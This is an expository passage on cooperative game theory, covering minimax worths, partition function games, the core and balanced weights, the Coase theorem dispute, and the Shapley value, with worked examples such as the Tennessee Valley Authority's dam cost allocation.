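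Kohlberg and Neyman trace the doubt about minimax worths back to von Neumann and Morgenstern and to Lloyd Shapley, who pointed out in 1953 that the characteristic function treats a threat that hurts only its target the same as one that hurts both sides. The distinction does not affect the value in constant-sum games, where hurting the other side always helps one's own, or in pure trade, where outsiders cannot affect what a group earns from its own goods.

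### The superadditive cover

Minimax worths are superadditive because two separate groups that merge can still use the strategies that guaranteed each its worth. Worths calculated by other methods or estimated from data need not be superadditive.

The superadditive cover is the usual repair. It replaces v(S) with the most that the members of S could earn by splitting up in the best way and pooling what they earn:

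w(S) = max [v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ)],

where the maximum runs over every way of dividing S into separate groups T₁, …, Tₖ, including leaving S whole. Suppose that each of three shopkeepers earns 4 alone, any two earn 6 in a joint shop because their staff quarrel, and all three earn 11 together. In the cover a pair is worth 8 and all three are worth 12, since they can keep separate shops and share the takings.

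The superadditive cover can assign a group more than it can earn if one group's worth depends on what the others do. In the game of generous and selfish players, a single player has a defensive-equilibrium worth of 5 and a pair has only 4, so the worths are not superadditive. The cover raises the pair's worth to 10 and that of all three players to 15 by adding up the single players' worths, but the three can never earn more than 12 in total. Each single player's 5 relies on the other two being generous partners, which cannot happen for all three players at once.

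### Threats among many players

Harsanyi's method for many players was complicated to compute. So was Myerson's method in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978), in which every set of players chooses a joint threat. Kohlberg and Neyman found a simple formula for Harsanyi's solution. For each coalition S, let δ(S) be the value of the zero-sum game in which S tries to maximize its own total minus the outsiders' total. The formula averages δ(S) over the coalitions of each size from 1 to n that include player i, then averages these n results to get player i's payoff. With two players, player 1 gets ½δ({1}) + ½v₁₂, the same as in Nash's solution.

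Suppose an official can approve or block all the building projects in a neighbourhood, each worth 1 to one of n developers. If the official forms a coalition with a fraction x of the developers and approves the projects, the coalition's total exceeds the outsiders' by xn − (1 − x)n = (2x − 1)n. This is positive when x is more than a half. Otherwise the coalition does better by blocking the projects, which makes the difference 0. For large n, averaging this difference over all x from 0 to 1 gives the official about n/4, a quarter of the projects' total value.

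Kohlberg and Neyman suggest using such figures to estimate how much an official could collect in bribes, and so how strong the penalties should be. If two officials must both approve, together they get about 42% of the total. If approval from either is enough, they get only about 8%, because a developer refused by one can turn to the other.

They also prove that theirs is the only solution that meets five conditions. Four of these resemble Shapley's own axioms, and the new one, balanced threats, requires that everyone get 0 if δ(S) = 0 for every coalition, including the grand coalition. The mathematics comes from an earlier paper, *Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018). The numbers δ(S) do not form an ordinary characteristic function, because δ(S) = −δ(N∖S), so δ(∅) is not usually 0.

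### When a group's worth depends on how outsiders organise

The methods so far assume that the players outside a coalition act together, but often they might not. A firm that stays out of a merger cares whether its rivals merge with each other, and a country outside a treaty cares how many others sign.

The game of generous and selfish players has the same difficulty. If each group maximizes its own total, a player acting alone gets 5 when the other two form a pair but only 1 when all three act alone, so no single number gives that player's worth.

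Robert Thrall and William Lucas dealt with this in 1963 by giving each coalition a worth v(S, P), which depends on the partition P, the way all the players divide into groups. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, survey the work that followed. A game in partition function form for the three players would be:

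| How the players group | Worth of each group |
|---|---|
| All three together | 12 |
| A pair and a single player | 4 for the pair, 5 for the single player |
| All three separate | 1 each |

Three separate players now earn 3 in total rather than 15. But the extra detail requires ten numbers rather than seven for a three-player game, and 562,595 rather than 1,023 for a ten-player game.

de Clippel and Serrano (2005), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, say that a game has positive externalities if a coalition gains, or at least does not lose, when outsiders merge, and negative externalities in the opposite case. The single player above gains when the other two form a pair, as a firm outside a cartel does when the cartel cuts output and the price rises. Macho-Stadler and colleagues note a further complication, which Isa Hafalir found in 2007. With externalities, a natural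 version of superadditivity no longer guarantees that the grand coalition produces the largest total.

### Myerson's value for partition function games

Myerson's *Values of games in partition function form* (1977) was the first paper to extend the Shapley value to these games. Its solution is the only one that satisfies three axioms. Symmetry requires that payoffs not depend on players' names. Additivity requires that each player's payoff in the sum of two games equal the sum of their payoffs in the two. The carrier axiom requires that if the worth of every coalition depends only on a certain set of players, those players share the whole worth of the grand coalition.

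For three players, Myerson's general formula gives player 1

⅓v(123) + ⅔v(1 | 23) − ⅓v(1 | 2, 3) − ⅓v(23) + ⅙[v(12) + v(13)] − ⅓[v(2 | 13) + v(3 | 12)] + ⅙[v(2 | 1, 3) + v(3 | 1, 2)],

where v(1 | 23) is player 1's worth when players 2 and 3 form a pair, and v(1 | 2, 3) is player 1's worth when they stay separate. The weight on v(1 | 2, 3) is negative, so if player 1 could earn more when everyone is separate, player 1 would receive less.

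Macho-Stadler and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two games in which the grand coalition is worth 1. In game A, player 1 also earns 1 alone if players 2 and 3 form a pair. In game B, player 1 earns 1 alone if players 2 and 3 stay separate. All other worths are 0. Myerson's value gives player 1 everything in game A, although players 2 and 3 could reduce player 1's solo earnings to 0 by separating. In game B it gives player 1 nothing, even though nobody else can earn anything alone.

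Later solutions reduce the partition function to an ordinary characteristic function and then take its Shapley value. They differ in their assumptions about how outsiders group themselves. De Clippel and Serrano assumed that outsiders all stay separate and called the result the externality-free value. Ben McQuillin assumed in 2009 that outsiders form a single group. In 2007, Macho-Stadler and colleagues averaged over the possible arrangements of outsiders.

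| Solution | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson | (1, 0, 0) | (0, ½, ½) |
| Outsiders separate | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅔, ⅙, ⅙) |
| Outsiders united | (⅔, ⅙, ⅙) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Average of arrangements | (½, ¼, ¼) | (½, ¼, ¼) |

De Clippel and Serrano also found limits on what a player can get under a reasonable solution. They require that players share the whole worth of the grand coalition, that players' names make no difference, and that a player who contributes at least as much in one game as in another gets at least as much in the first. To find a player's limits, they assume that outsiders organise in the worst way for that player, then in the best way, and take the Shapley value each time. In both games here, player 1 must get between ⅓ and ⅔. The three later solutions stay within these limits, while Myerson's payments of 1 and 0 fall outside them.

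Choosing among the other three requires knowing something about the outsiders. If competition law prevents the remaining firms in an industry from merging, it is reasonable to assume they stay separate. If they already negotiate through a trade association, treating them as one group is more accurate.

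## Finding divisions that no group can improve on: the core

Once every coalition has a worth, the modeller can ask which divisions would survive if groups were free to leave. A coalition can improve on a division when its members get less in total than the coalition is worth, because they could then leave, share their worth and all be better off. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on. A division x belongs to it if

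Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S) for every coalition S,

where the sum runs over the members of S. Because the grand coalition is one of these coalitions, the players must share the whole of v(N). Serrano traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 of the "final settlements" of an economy, and credits Donald Gillies with bringing it into game theory in 1959.

In the water game, A and B can save 10 together, as can A and C, and all three can save 20. A and C must together get at least 10, so B can get at most 10, and the same limit applies to C. Any split of the 20 that respects these limits, with no negative shares, is in the core. The equal split qualifies, but (0, 0, 20) does not, because A and B could save 10 on their own. The core also contains (20, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10), so it rules out some divisions but still allows A to get everything or nothing.

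### The least total that satisfies every coalition

In other games the core is empty. To find out, the modeller can ignore v(N) for a moment and ask how much money it would take to satisfy everybody:

minimize x₁ + … + xₙ, subject to Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

Finding the smallest total payoff that gives every coalition at least its worth is a linear programme, a problem of minimizing or maximizing a sum subject to linear inequalities, and computers solve such problems routinely. The minimum cannot be less than v(N), the worth of the grand coalition, because that coalition must also receive at least its worth. If the minimum equals v(N), the core consists of all the divisions that achieve it. If the minimum is larger, v(N) is too small to give every coalition its worth and the core is empty.

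Myerson's textbook has a game in which any two of three players can agree to share 300. A single player gets nothing, and all three together also have 300. The inequalities for the pairs are

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 300, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 300, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 300.

Adding the inequalities x₁ + x₂ ≥ 300, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 300 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 300 gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 900, so the total must be at least 450. Paying each player 150 satisfies all three, so 450 is the least total that works. The players have only 300 to divide, so the core is empty. At (100, 100, 100), for example, any two players could leave and take 150 each. At (150, 150, 0), the third player could offer one of the others 160 and keep 140.

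### Balanced weights

The step of adding the three inequalities works in general. Give each coalition S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, chosen so that for each player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Weights of this kind are called balanced. Multiply each coalition's inequality by its weight and add them all up. Each xᵢ then appears with a total weight of 1, which leaves

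x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ Σ λ(S)v(S).

Every set of balanced weights therefore gives a lower limit on the total needed. The search for the highest such limit is itself a linear programme, known as the dual of the original one, and the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the highest limit equals the least total. Hence the core is non-empty if and only if

Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balanced weights.

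Olga Bondareva proved this in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967. Manea (2017), in the lecture notes *Cooperative Games*, explains the weights as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time to spread over different coalitions, and a coalition S that works for a fraction λ(S) of the time produces that fraction of its worth. The core is empty when the players could produce more under some way of dividing their time than the grand coalition does. In the 300 game, each pair could work half the time. This would fully occupy every player, and the three pairs would earn 150 each, or 450 in all.

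In a superadditive three-player game, the only timetable that needs checking is the one in which each pair works together half the time, so the core is non-empty exactly when v({1, 2}) + v({1, 3}) + v({2, 3}) ≤ 2v(N). Larger games have many more timetables to check, but two simpler tests sometimes settle whether the core is empty.

The core is never empty in a convex game, where a player always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. If the players join one at a time and each receives what they add, the resulting division is in the core. Each member of a coalition S joins a group that includes everyone they would have joined if only S's members were joining in the same order, so together the members of S get at least v(S). The water game is convex, and the order A, B, C gives (0, 10, 10). A gets nothing because the first player to join has nobody to save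 money with.

The other test applies when each coalition either wins a fixed prize or gets nothing. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, set out the standard result that the core is empty unless some players are indispensable to every winning coalition. If there are such players, the core contains every split of the prize among them. The 300 game has no indispensable player, so its core is empty. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) applies the result to countries negotiating a coherent set of agreements, where the indispensable countries take the whole surplus. The core does not determine how they share it, so the paper uses a separate bargaining model to arrive at equal shares.

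### A vote that side payments unsettle

In the three-person vote from Kaneko and Wooders, voters 1 and 2 get 10 each from option x, and voter 3 gets 15 from option y. Without side payments, x passes, and the result is stable because no majority prefers y.

If voters can pay one another, a majority can choose the option with the larger total for its members and share that total. Voters 1 and 2 are worth 20 together, and either of them is worth 15 with voter 3. Each voter belongs to two pairs, so the three voters' payoffs must total at least (20 + 15 + 15)/2 = 25 if no pair is to do better on its own. The most that all three can get is 20, so the core is empty, even though the voters' preferences are the same as before.

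Whether the core is empty depends on how much voter 3 gains from option y. Suppose this gain is t, where t is at most 20. Voter 3 and either of the others can together secure 10 from x or t from y, whichever is larger, so the core is empty exactly when t is above 10. If t is 10 or less, the only division in the core is (10, 10, 0), which is also the outcome without side payments.

Mamoru Kaneko found in 1975 that this holds for majority votes generally. When payments are possible, the core is non-empty only if every majority has the same favourite option, and then the voters choose it and nobody pays anybody. An outcome in which money changes hands is therefore never in the core, even when payments seem most useful. If voter 3 got 25 from y, for example, y would be the efficient choice and voter 3 could afford to buy a vote, but satisfying every pair would take 35 in total, and only 25 would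 be available.

### Subsidies and fines

If the players do not have enough to satisfy every coalition, an outsider could make up the difference. Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment, made only if all the players stay together, that makes the core non-empty. It equals the smallest total found by the linear programme minus v(N), so it is 150 in the 300 game and 5 in the vote.

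An outsider could also fine coalitions for leaving. The ε-core is the set of divisions of v(N) that no coalition could improve on if it had to pay a fine of ε to leave. The least core is the ε-core with the smallest fine for which such a division exists. In the 300 game, the inequalities for the pairs become xᵢ + xⱼ ≥ 300 − ε, and adding them gives 600 ≥ 900 − 3ε, so the smallest fine is 100.

Strass (2024) gives an example with three hospitals in the lecture *Cooperative Games: Definition and the Core*. An X-ray machine that serves one or two hospitals costs $5 million, and one that serves all three costs $9 million. Compared with buying separate machines, the three hospitals together save $6 million by sharing the large one, and any two together save $5 million by sharing a small one. If the three split their saving equally, each saves $2 million, but two of them could leave and save $2.5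 million each. The three hospitals would then spend $10 million in total instead of $9 million.

A subsidy of $1.5 million would keep the hospitals together, as would a fine of $1 million on any pair that left. The subsidy is larger than the $1 million of waste it would prevent, so a health authority counting only its own budget would not pay it. The fine would cost nothing if it deterred pairs from leaving, but the authority would need the power to impose it.

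Subsidies can be much larger relative to what the players earn. Suppose seven players can win a prize of 1 if their coalition contains one of seven particular trios, arranged so that any two trios share exactly one player and each player belongs to three trios. Each trio must get at least 1. Adding these seven requirements counts each player's share three times, so the least total that satisfies them all is 7/3. The grand coalition earns only 1, even though the game is superadditive, so the players could never win two prizes by splitting up. Bachrach and colleagues use larger arrangements of this kind to show that the least total in a superadditive game with n players can come close to √n times v(N), and they prove that it never exceeds this bound. If a coalition's worth in such a game depends only on its size, a total of 2v(N) is always enough.

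Calculating the subsidy can also be hard, because the linear programme has an inequality for each coalition and the number of coalitions doubles with each extra player. Take a voting body in which members have different numbers of votes, the votes add up to 2K, and K votes win the prize of 1. If the members can split into two camps with exactly K votes each, both camps can win, so the least total is at least 2. If they cannot, paying members in proportion to their votes satisfies every coalition with a total slightly less than 2. Calculating the subsidy therefore also shows whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and no known method does that quickly for every long list. Bachrach and colleagues give a fast method for bodies with small vote counts, and another that approximates the subsidy as closely as desired when the counts are large.

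### More players of the same kinds

The core can also be empty because there are too few players. If there are six hospitals instead of three, they can form three pairs, buy three small machines and save $2.5 million each. No group can do better, so the division is stable without a subsidy.

Myerson's textbook treats this as a general method, called replication, in which the modeller makes k copies of each player. With two copies of each player in the 300 game, each of the three pairs can form once, and everyone gets 150. This carries out the timetable from the dual programme, except that a different copy of each player works with each partner, instead of one player splitting their time equally between the two.

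When k is odd, one player is left without a partner. The 3k players together have 450k − 150, so an equal split gives each 150 − 50/k. That is 100 for the original three players, about 133 for nine, and about 149.50 for 303. The core is still empty, but each member of a pair that left would gain only 50/k, so a small cost of leaving would keep everyone in the group. As the population grows, payoffs approach the 150 each that solved the original linear programme. Similarly, the core in large markets approaches the divisions that competitive prices would produce.

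Replicating the players makes sense only if the groups can act separately. Six hospitals can buy three machines, but six voters on one committee still have to make a single choice between x and y.

### The nucleolus of the vote

The nucleolus, which makes the largest dissatisfaction of any coalition as small as possible, gives an answer for the vote even though the core is empty. The pairs need at least 50 when their totals are added, and any division of 20 gives them 40, since each voter belongs to two pairs. The dissatisfactions of the three pairs therefore add up to 10, and the largest is as small as possible when each is 10/3. That means

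x₁ + x₂ = 20 − 10/3, x₁ + x₃ = 15 − 10/3, x₂ + x₃ = 15 − 10/3,

which gives payoffs of about 8.33 to each of voters 1 and 2, and 3.33 to voter 3. The voters choose x, and each member of the majority pays voter 3 about 1.67.

Kaneko and Wooders note that the nucleolus is in the core whenever the core is non-empty, and in the ε-core whenever the ε-core is non-empty. In the vote, a fine of 10/3 on any pair that broke the agreement would make this division stable. Without a fine, voters 1 and 2 could stop paying.

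### What an empty core does and does not imply

Serrano describes a game with an empty core as one of strong instability, since some coalition can object to any proposal. Myerson warns in his textbook against concluding that the players will keep replacing one proposal with another forever. If the modeller specifies who can make offers, when, and what happens after a refusal, the resulting game has an equilibrium under weak conditions, so the theory still predicts some outcome. Suppose player 1 in the 300 game may make one offer to one other player, after which the game ends. Player 1 offers a small amount, and the other player accepts because the alternative is nothing. An empty core implies only that some coalition could have done better if its members had been able to negotiate effectively. Here the rules prevented players 2 and 3 from making a deal.

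Myerson also has two doubts about assuming that players will end up in the core when it is not empty. If agreements are binding, players who have already signed up to a division outside the core cannot leave it, however much they would gain. If agreements are not binding, a player who is invited to leave has to consider what the new partner will do next. This second doubt also applies to the 300 game. Suppose the players have agreed on 100 each, and player 1 proposes to player 2 that they leave and take 150 each. If player 2 accepts, player 3 can then leave player 2 with nothing by offering 200 to player 1, so a cautious player 2 might prefer to keep the 100.

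Motty Perry and Philip Reny (1994) described bargaining rules under which the core is the right prediction. Any player can propose a coalition and a split at any moment, and the proposal becomes binding when everyone in the coalition accepts. A later agreement can replace it only if it includes all of those players, so nobody who joins a breakaway group risks being abandoned. Every equilibrium in which players respond only to the current state of the negotiations leads to a core division, and every core division can result from such an equilibrium, provided that each smaller group of players would also have a non-empty core if it bargained alone. When this condition fails, as Manea points out, no such equilibrium exists.

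### The dispute over the Coase theorem

The Coase theorem says that if bargaining costs nothing and property rights are clear, people who affect one another will agree on the efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights. Ronald Coase argued for it in 1960 using examples with two parties, and George Stigler named it in 1966. In the farmers' case, the drain gets built either way. If the second farmer's consent is required, the first pays for it. If it isn't, the second would pay at most 3 to stop a project worth 10 to the first.

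Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen argued in 1981 that the theorem can fail with three parties. In their example, the smoke from two factories, A and B, harms a laundry, C. On their own, the firms earn 3,000, 8,000 and 24,000 per period. Their other possible profits are:

| Firms in the agreement | Profit apart | Profit together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| A and C | 27,000 | 31,000 | 4,000 |
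| B and C | 32,000 | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| A, B and C | 35,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 |

The best outcome is for both factories to close, which lets the laundry earn 40,000. If the factories are liable for the smoke, they close, because together they can earn only 15,000 and would have to compensate the laundry for a loss of 16,000. If they are not liable, the laundry has to pay them to close, and the pairs can compete over the terms. Each pair can gain 4,000 on its own, so satisfying all the pairs requires a total gain of 6,000, but only 5,000 is available. The core is therefore empty, and who holds the rights affects whether the firms can reach a stable, efficient agreement.

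The gains have the same structure as the hospitals' savings and differ from the 300 game only because the third firm adds something. Robson (2012) proved in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* that Coasean bargaining among three parties is always equivalent to a majority game of this type, in which the pairs may have different worths.

In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981), a comment with almost the same title as Aivazian and Callen's article, Coase accepted their arithmetic but not their conclusion. Suppose the laundry closes the factories and A, B and C get 4,750, 9,750 and 25,500. B and C, who together get 35,250, could then leave and earn 36,000. Coase worked out what would happen if pairs of firms kept making new agreements and splitting each gain equally. Over time, the firms' average profits would settle at about 4,333, 9,333 and 25,333, which is less for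 each than under the original agreement. He concluded that the laundry could always offer terms that all three preferred to endless renegotiation.

Coase also pointed out that real contracts penalize people who break them. The factories could each promise to pay the laundry 10,000 per period if they reopened, and the laundry could promise 20,000 to any factory it left out of a new agreement. With these penalties, nobody would gain by leaving the original agreement.

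The argument from averages works only if the firms look ahead. B and C gain 750 immediately by leaving, and they will refrain only if they expect others to undo their agreement. The argument from penalties is more convincing, but it changes the problem by making agreements binding. Suppose B and C sign a binding agreement before A can. The three firms then earn 39,000 in total, 1,000 less than if A joined, so all three still have a reason to reach the efficient outcome. But A can no longer play the others off against each other and will probably get little more than 3,000. Binding contracts can therefore restore efficiency, but the division of the profits depends on who signs first.

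Coase ended by saying that a world without transaction costs was worth studying only as a step towards the real one. Aivazian and Callen replied in 2003 that such costs can make the problem worse. If the cost of an agreement rises faster than the number of people in it, the agreement among all three becomes expensive compared with the agreements between pairs. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) showed in *The empty core in the Coase theorem* that if each participant adds the same cost instead, the condition for an empty core does not change. If each additional participant adds less than the one before, or every agreement costs the same, the core is less likely to be empty.

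Guzzini and Palestrini also considered the cost to a firm's reputation when it breaks an agreement. If this cost rises with each broken agreement and is large enough, an agreement among all three firms becomes stable even without penalty clauses. They add that the firms may still not reach such an agreement. In laboratory bargaining, people settle on inefficient agreements more often when the core is empty.

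Gonzalez, Marciano and Solal (2017) showed in *The social cost problem, rights and the (non)empty core* that, with one polluter and several victims, only two legal rules always leave the core non-empty. Under one, the polluter may pollute freely unless paid to stop, and under the other, the polluter needs every victim's consent.

The core can be empty under a rule between these extremes. Suppose a factory earns 10, its smoke costs each of three neighbours 1, and it needs the consent of any two of them. The factory and two neighbours can get 8 by ignoring the third, while all four together get 7, so a division in the core can give no neighbour more than −1. But any two neighbours can get 0 by refusing consent, so they will not accept a combined −2. Requiring unanimous consent removes the conflict by giving every neighbour a veto, but one person could then block an agreement that everyone else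 wants. Gonzalez and colleagues prove that no rule can always provide a non-empty core, full compensation for the victims and no individual veto.

*Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) reports that Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva showed in 2016 that the Coase theorem holds in general only for one polluter and one victim, though bargaining among more people can still improve on having no agreement. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) describes difficulties that arise even with two parties. The claim that the outcome is the same whoever holds the rights depends on utility being transferable. For example, a spouse who wants a divorce may be unable to compensate the other for losing time with their children. The couple might then stay married if the law requires both to consent, but divorce if either can decide alone.

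Private information can also prevent efficient agreements. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an object, and either might value it more, no voluntary bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values it more, unless an outsider subsidizes them. The characteristic function assigns a pair its full worth on the assumption that its members can find the best deal, but two people who have reason to hide what they would accept may not find it.

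## Dividing by contribution: the Shapley value

The core leaves the savings in the water game largely undecided, since municipality A may get anything from 0 to 20. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that picks a single division in every game, including games with an empty core. It gives each player the average amount by which they raise the worth of the group they join.

### Players entering a room

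Suppose the players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each receives what they add to the worth of the group already inside. In the water game, A and B save 10, A and C save 10, B and C save nothing, and all three save 20. The six possible orders are equally likely:

| Order | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
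| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley value is (10, 5, 5). It happens to equal the nucleolus here, though the two rules often differ.

With n players, player i finds exactly the coalition S in the room if the members of S entered earlier and everyone else comes later. The members of S can enter in |S|! orders and the latecomers in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, out of n! orders in all. Player i's average payment is therefore

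φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i, including the empty group. With three players, the weights are ⅓ for entering first, ⅙ for entering second after either of the other two, and ⅓ for entering last. The payments in each order add up to v(N), so the averages do too.

Serrano uses the value to measure power in a parliament of 100 seats, where any group of parties with at least 51 seats is worth 1. A party adds 1 when it turns a losing group into a winning one, and nothing otherwise.

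| Seats | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| One party with 90, five with 2 | 1 for the large party, 0 for the others |
| One party with 35, five with 13 | 1/3 for the large party, 2/15 for each of the others |
| Two parties with 48, four with 1 | 0.3 for each large party, 0.1 for each small one |
| Two parties with 46, one with 5, three with 1 | 1/3 for each of the three largest, 0 for the others |

The party with 35 seats turns a coalition into a majority only when it enters third or fourth, which happens in a third of the orders. In the last parliament, any two of the three largest parties have a majority, so the party with 5 seats has as much power as the one with 46. The core is empty in every case except the 90-seat one, because no party is indispensable in the others.

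### Shapley's axioms and the proof

Shapley did not start from random orders. He listed properties that a rule for dividing v(N) should have, and proved that only one rule has them all. Serrano gives four:

- **Efficiency.** The payoffs add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
- **Dummy player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
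- **Additivity.** If the worths in one game are the sums of the worths in two others, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs in those two.

The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives only three axioms because Shapley originally combined efficiency and the dummy property into one carrier axiom.

The proof breaks games into simple ones called carrier games. For any coalition R, the carrier game u_R gives a worth of 1 to every coalition that contains all of R, and 0 to the rest.

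1. Take a carrier game multiplied by a number d. Players outside R add nothing, so they get 0. The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency these add up to d. Each member of R therefore gets d/|R|.
2. Every game is a sum of such pieces. To find them, start with single players and set d({i}) = v({i}). For each larger coalition R, let d(R) be v(R) minus the d's of all the smaller coalitions inside R.
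3. By additivity, each player's payoff is the sum of their shares in the pieces: φᵢ(v) = Σ d(R)/|R|, over all coalitions R that contain i. The axioms therefore allow at most one rule.
4. The averages over random orders satisfy all four axioms, so they are that rule.

In the water game, d is 10 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 0 for every other coalition. A splits 10 equally with each of the other two, which again gives (10, 5, 5). In the hospital game, any two of the three hospitals could save 5 by sharing an X-ray machine, and all three together could save 6. Each pair therefore has d = 5, and the grand coalition has d = 6 − 15 = −9. Each hospital gets 2.5 + 2.5 − 3 = 2.

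### Bargaining today or tomorrow

Additivity is the least obvious of the axioms. Myerson (1991) argues for a version of it called linearity. Suppose the players will face game v with probability p and game w otherwise. If they bargain after learning which game it is, player i's expected payoff is pφᵢ(v) + (1 − p)φᵢ(w). If they bargain beforehand and agree on a plan for both cases, each coalition's worth is its expected worth across the two games, so player i gets φᵢ(pv + (1 − p)w). Linearity requires these to be equal, so that no player's expected payoff depends on when they bargain.

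Additivity follows from linearity, symmetry and efficiency. By symmetry and efficiency, every player gets 0 in the game where every coalition is worth 0. Mixing v + w half and half with that game therefore gives φ(½v + ½w) = ½φ(v + w) by linearity. Linearity also gives φ(½v + ½w) = ½φ(v) + ½φ(w), so φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

For example, suppose the savings from a joint water plant depend on a coin toss. On heads, the plant saves 20 if A joins with B, C or both. On tails, it saves 20 only if all three join. Before the toss, the average worths are 10 for A and B, 10 for A and C, 0 for B and C, and 20 for all three. These are the worths in the original water game.

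| Rule | Heads | Tails | Average if they wait | Bargaining today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (13.3, 3.3, 3.3) | (6.7, 6.7, 6.7) | (10, 5, 5) | (10, 5, 5) |
| Nucleolus | (20, 0, 0) | (6.7, 6.7, 6.7) | (13.3, 3.3, 3.3) | (10, 5, 5) |

Under the nucleolus, A would try to postpone the meeting, while B and C would want to sign at once. The argument holds only if the players are risk-neutral and can commit today to a plan for both results.

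### Losing equally from each other's withdrawal

Myerson's textbook also reaches the value by a route that compares what players can do to each other by leaving. Write φᵢ(N) for player i's payoff when everyone takes part and φᵢ(N∖{j}) for the payoff when j has withdrawn. The condition, called balanced contributions, is that for every two players i and j

φᵢ(N) − φᵢ(N∖{j}) = φⱼ(N) − φⱼ(N∖{i}).

Under the Shapley value, player i loses as much if j withdraws as j would lose if i withdrew. It is the only payoff rule that has this property in every group of players and divides each group's whole worth among its members.

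In the heads game with a prize of 1, player 1 can win with either or both of the others, and no one can win without player 1. The Shapley value is (⅔, ⅙, ⅙). If player 2 withdrew, players 1 and 3 would split the prize equally, so player 1 would fall from ⅔ to ½ and lose ⅙. If player 1 withdrew, player 2 would fall from ⅙ to 0 and also lose ⅙. Players 2 and 3 would each gain ⅓ from the other's absence, rising from ⅙ to ½.

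To see why the value is the only solution, fix i and add up the equations over all the other players j. With efficiency, this gives

φᵢ(N) = (1/n) [v(N) − v(N∖{i}) + Σ φᵢ(N∖{j})],

where the sum runs over every j other than i. The payoffs for n players thus follow from those for n − 1 players, and the chain goes down to single players, who get v({i}). The formula also describes the random orders. With probability 1/n, player i enters last and receives v(N) − v(N∖{i}). Otherwise some other player j enters last, and i's average payment is the value of the game without j.

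Myerson derived the condition in a more general model in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980). In that model, players cooperate by holding conferences, and a rule is fair if each conference benefits all its members equally.

A bargaining procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1996 leads to the same payoffs. As Serrano describes it, a player picked at random proposes a division, which takes effect if everyone accepts. If someone refuses, there is some chance that the proposer must leave with nothing while the others continue. If a failed proposer always leaves, A can propose to keep all 20 in the water game, because B and C would get nothing without A. If B proposes, A and C could get 5 each without B, so B offers them 5 each and keeps 10. The same goes for C. A therefore expects (20 + 5 + 5)/3 = 10, and B expects (0 + 10 + 5)/3 = 5. Hart and Mas-Colell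 showed that the expected payoffs equal the value however small the chance of having to leave, provided that players do not base their strategies on past rounds.

### The Tennessee Valley dams

The United States set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop the Tennessee River with multipurpose dams. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, the 1933 Act made the authority responsible for allocating the cost among the dams' purposes. The split mattered because the authority's electricity rates served as a yardstick for private companies. Time magazine reported the suspicion that the TVA was charging most of its expenses to navigation and flood control to make its power look cheap. For the Wilson, Wheeler and Norris dams, the authority assigned 52% of the $94 million cost to power.

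Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, gives a fuller set of TVA figures, taken from Ransmeier's 1942 study. The players are the three purposes, and c(S) is the lowest cost of a system serving only the purposes in S.

| Purposes served | Cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163,520 |
| Flood control | 140,826 |
| Power | 250,096 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301,607 |
| Navigation and power | 378,821 |
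| Flood control and power | 367,370 |
| All three | 412,584 |

Separate systems would cost 554,442, so combining them saves 141,858. To divide the cost, let the purposes join in random order and charge each what it adds. Navigation adds 163,520 if it comes first. It adds 301,607 − 140,826 = 160,781 after flood control, 378,821 − 250,096 = 128,725 after power, and 412,584 − 367,370 = 45,214 if it comes last. Its share is

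⅓(163,520) + ⅙(160,781) + ⅙(128,725) + ⅓(45,214) = 117,829.

The same calculation for the other two gives:

| Purpose | Added if first | Added if second | Added if last | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163,520 | 160,781 or 128,725 | 45,214 | 117,829 |
| Flood control | 140,826 | 138,087 or 117,274 | 33,763 | 100,756.5 |
| Power | 250,096 | 215,301 or 226,544 | 110,977 | 193,998.5 |

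The shares add up to 412,584, and power pays 47% of the total. A division of costs is in the core if no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone, and the Shapley division meets this condition. Each purpose pays well below its separate cost. Navigation and flood control together pay 218,585.5, compared with 301,607 if they were served alone. Navigation and power pay 311,827.5, compared with 378,821, and flood control and power pay 294,755, compared with 367,370.

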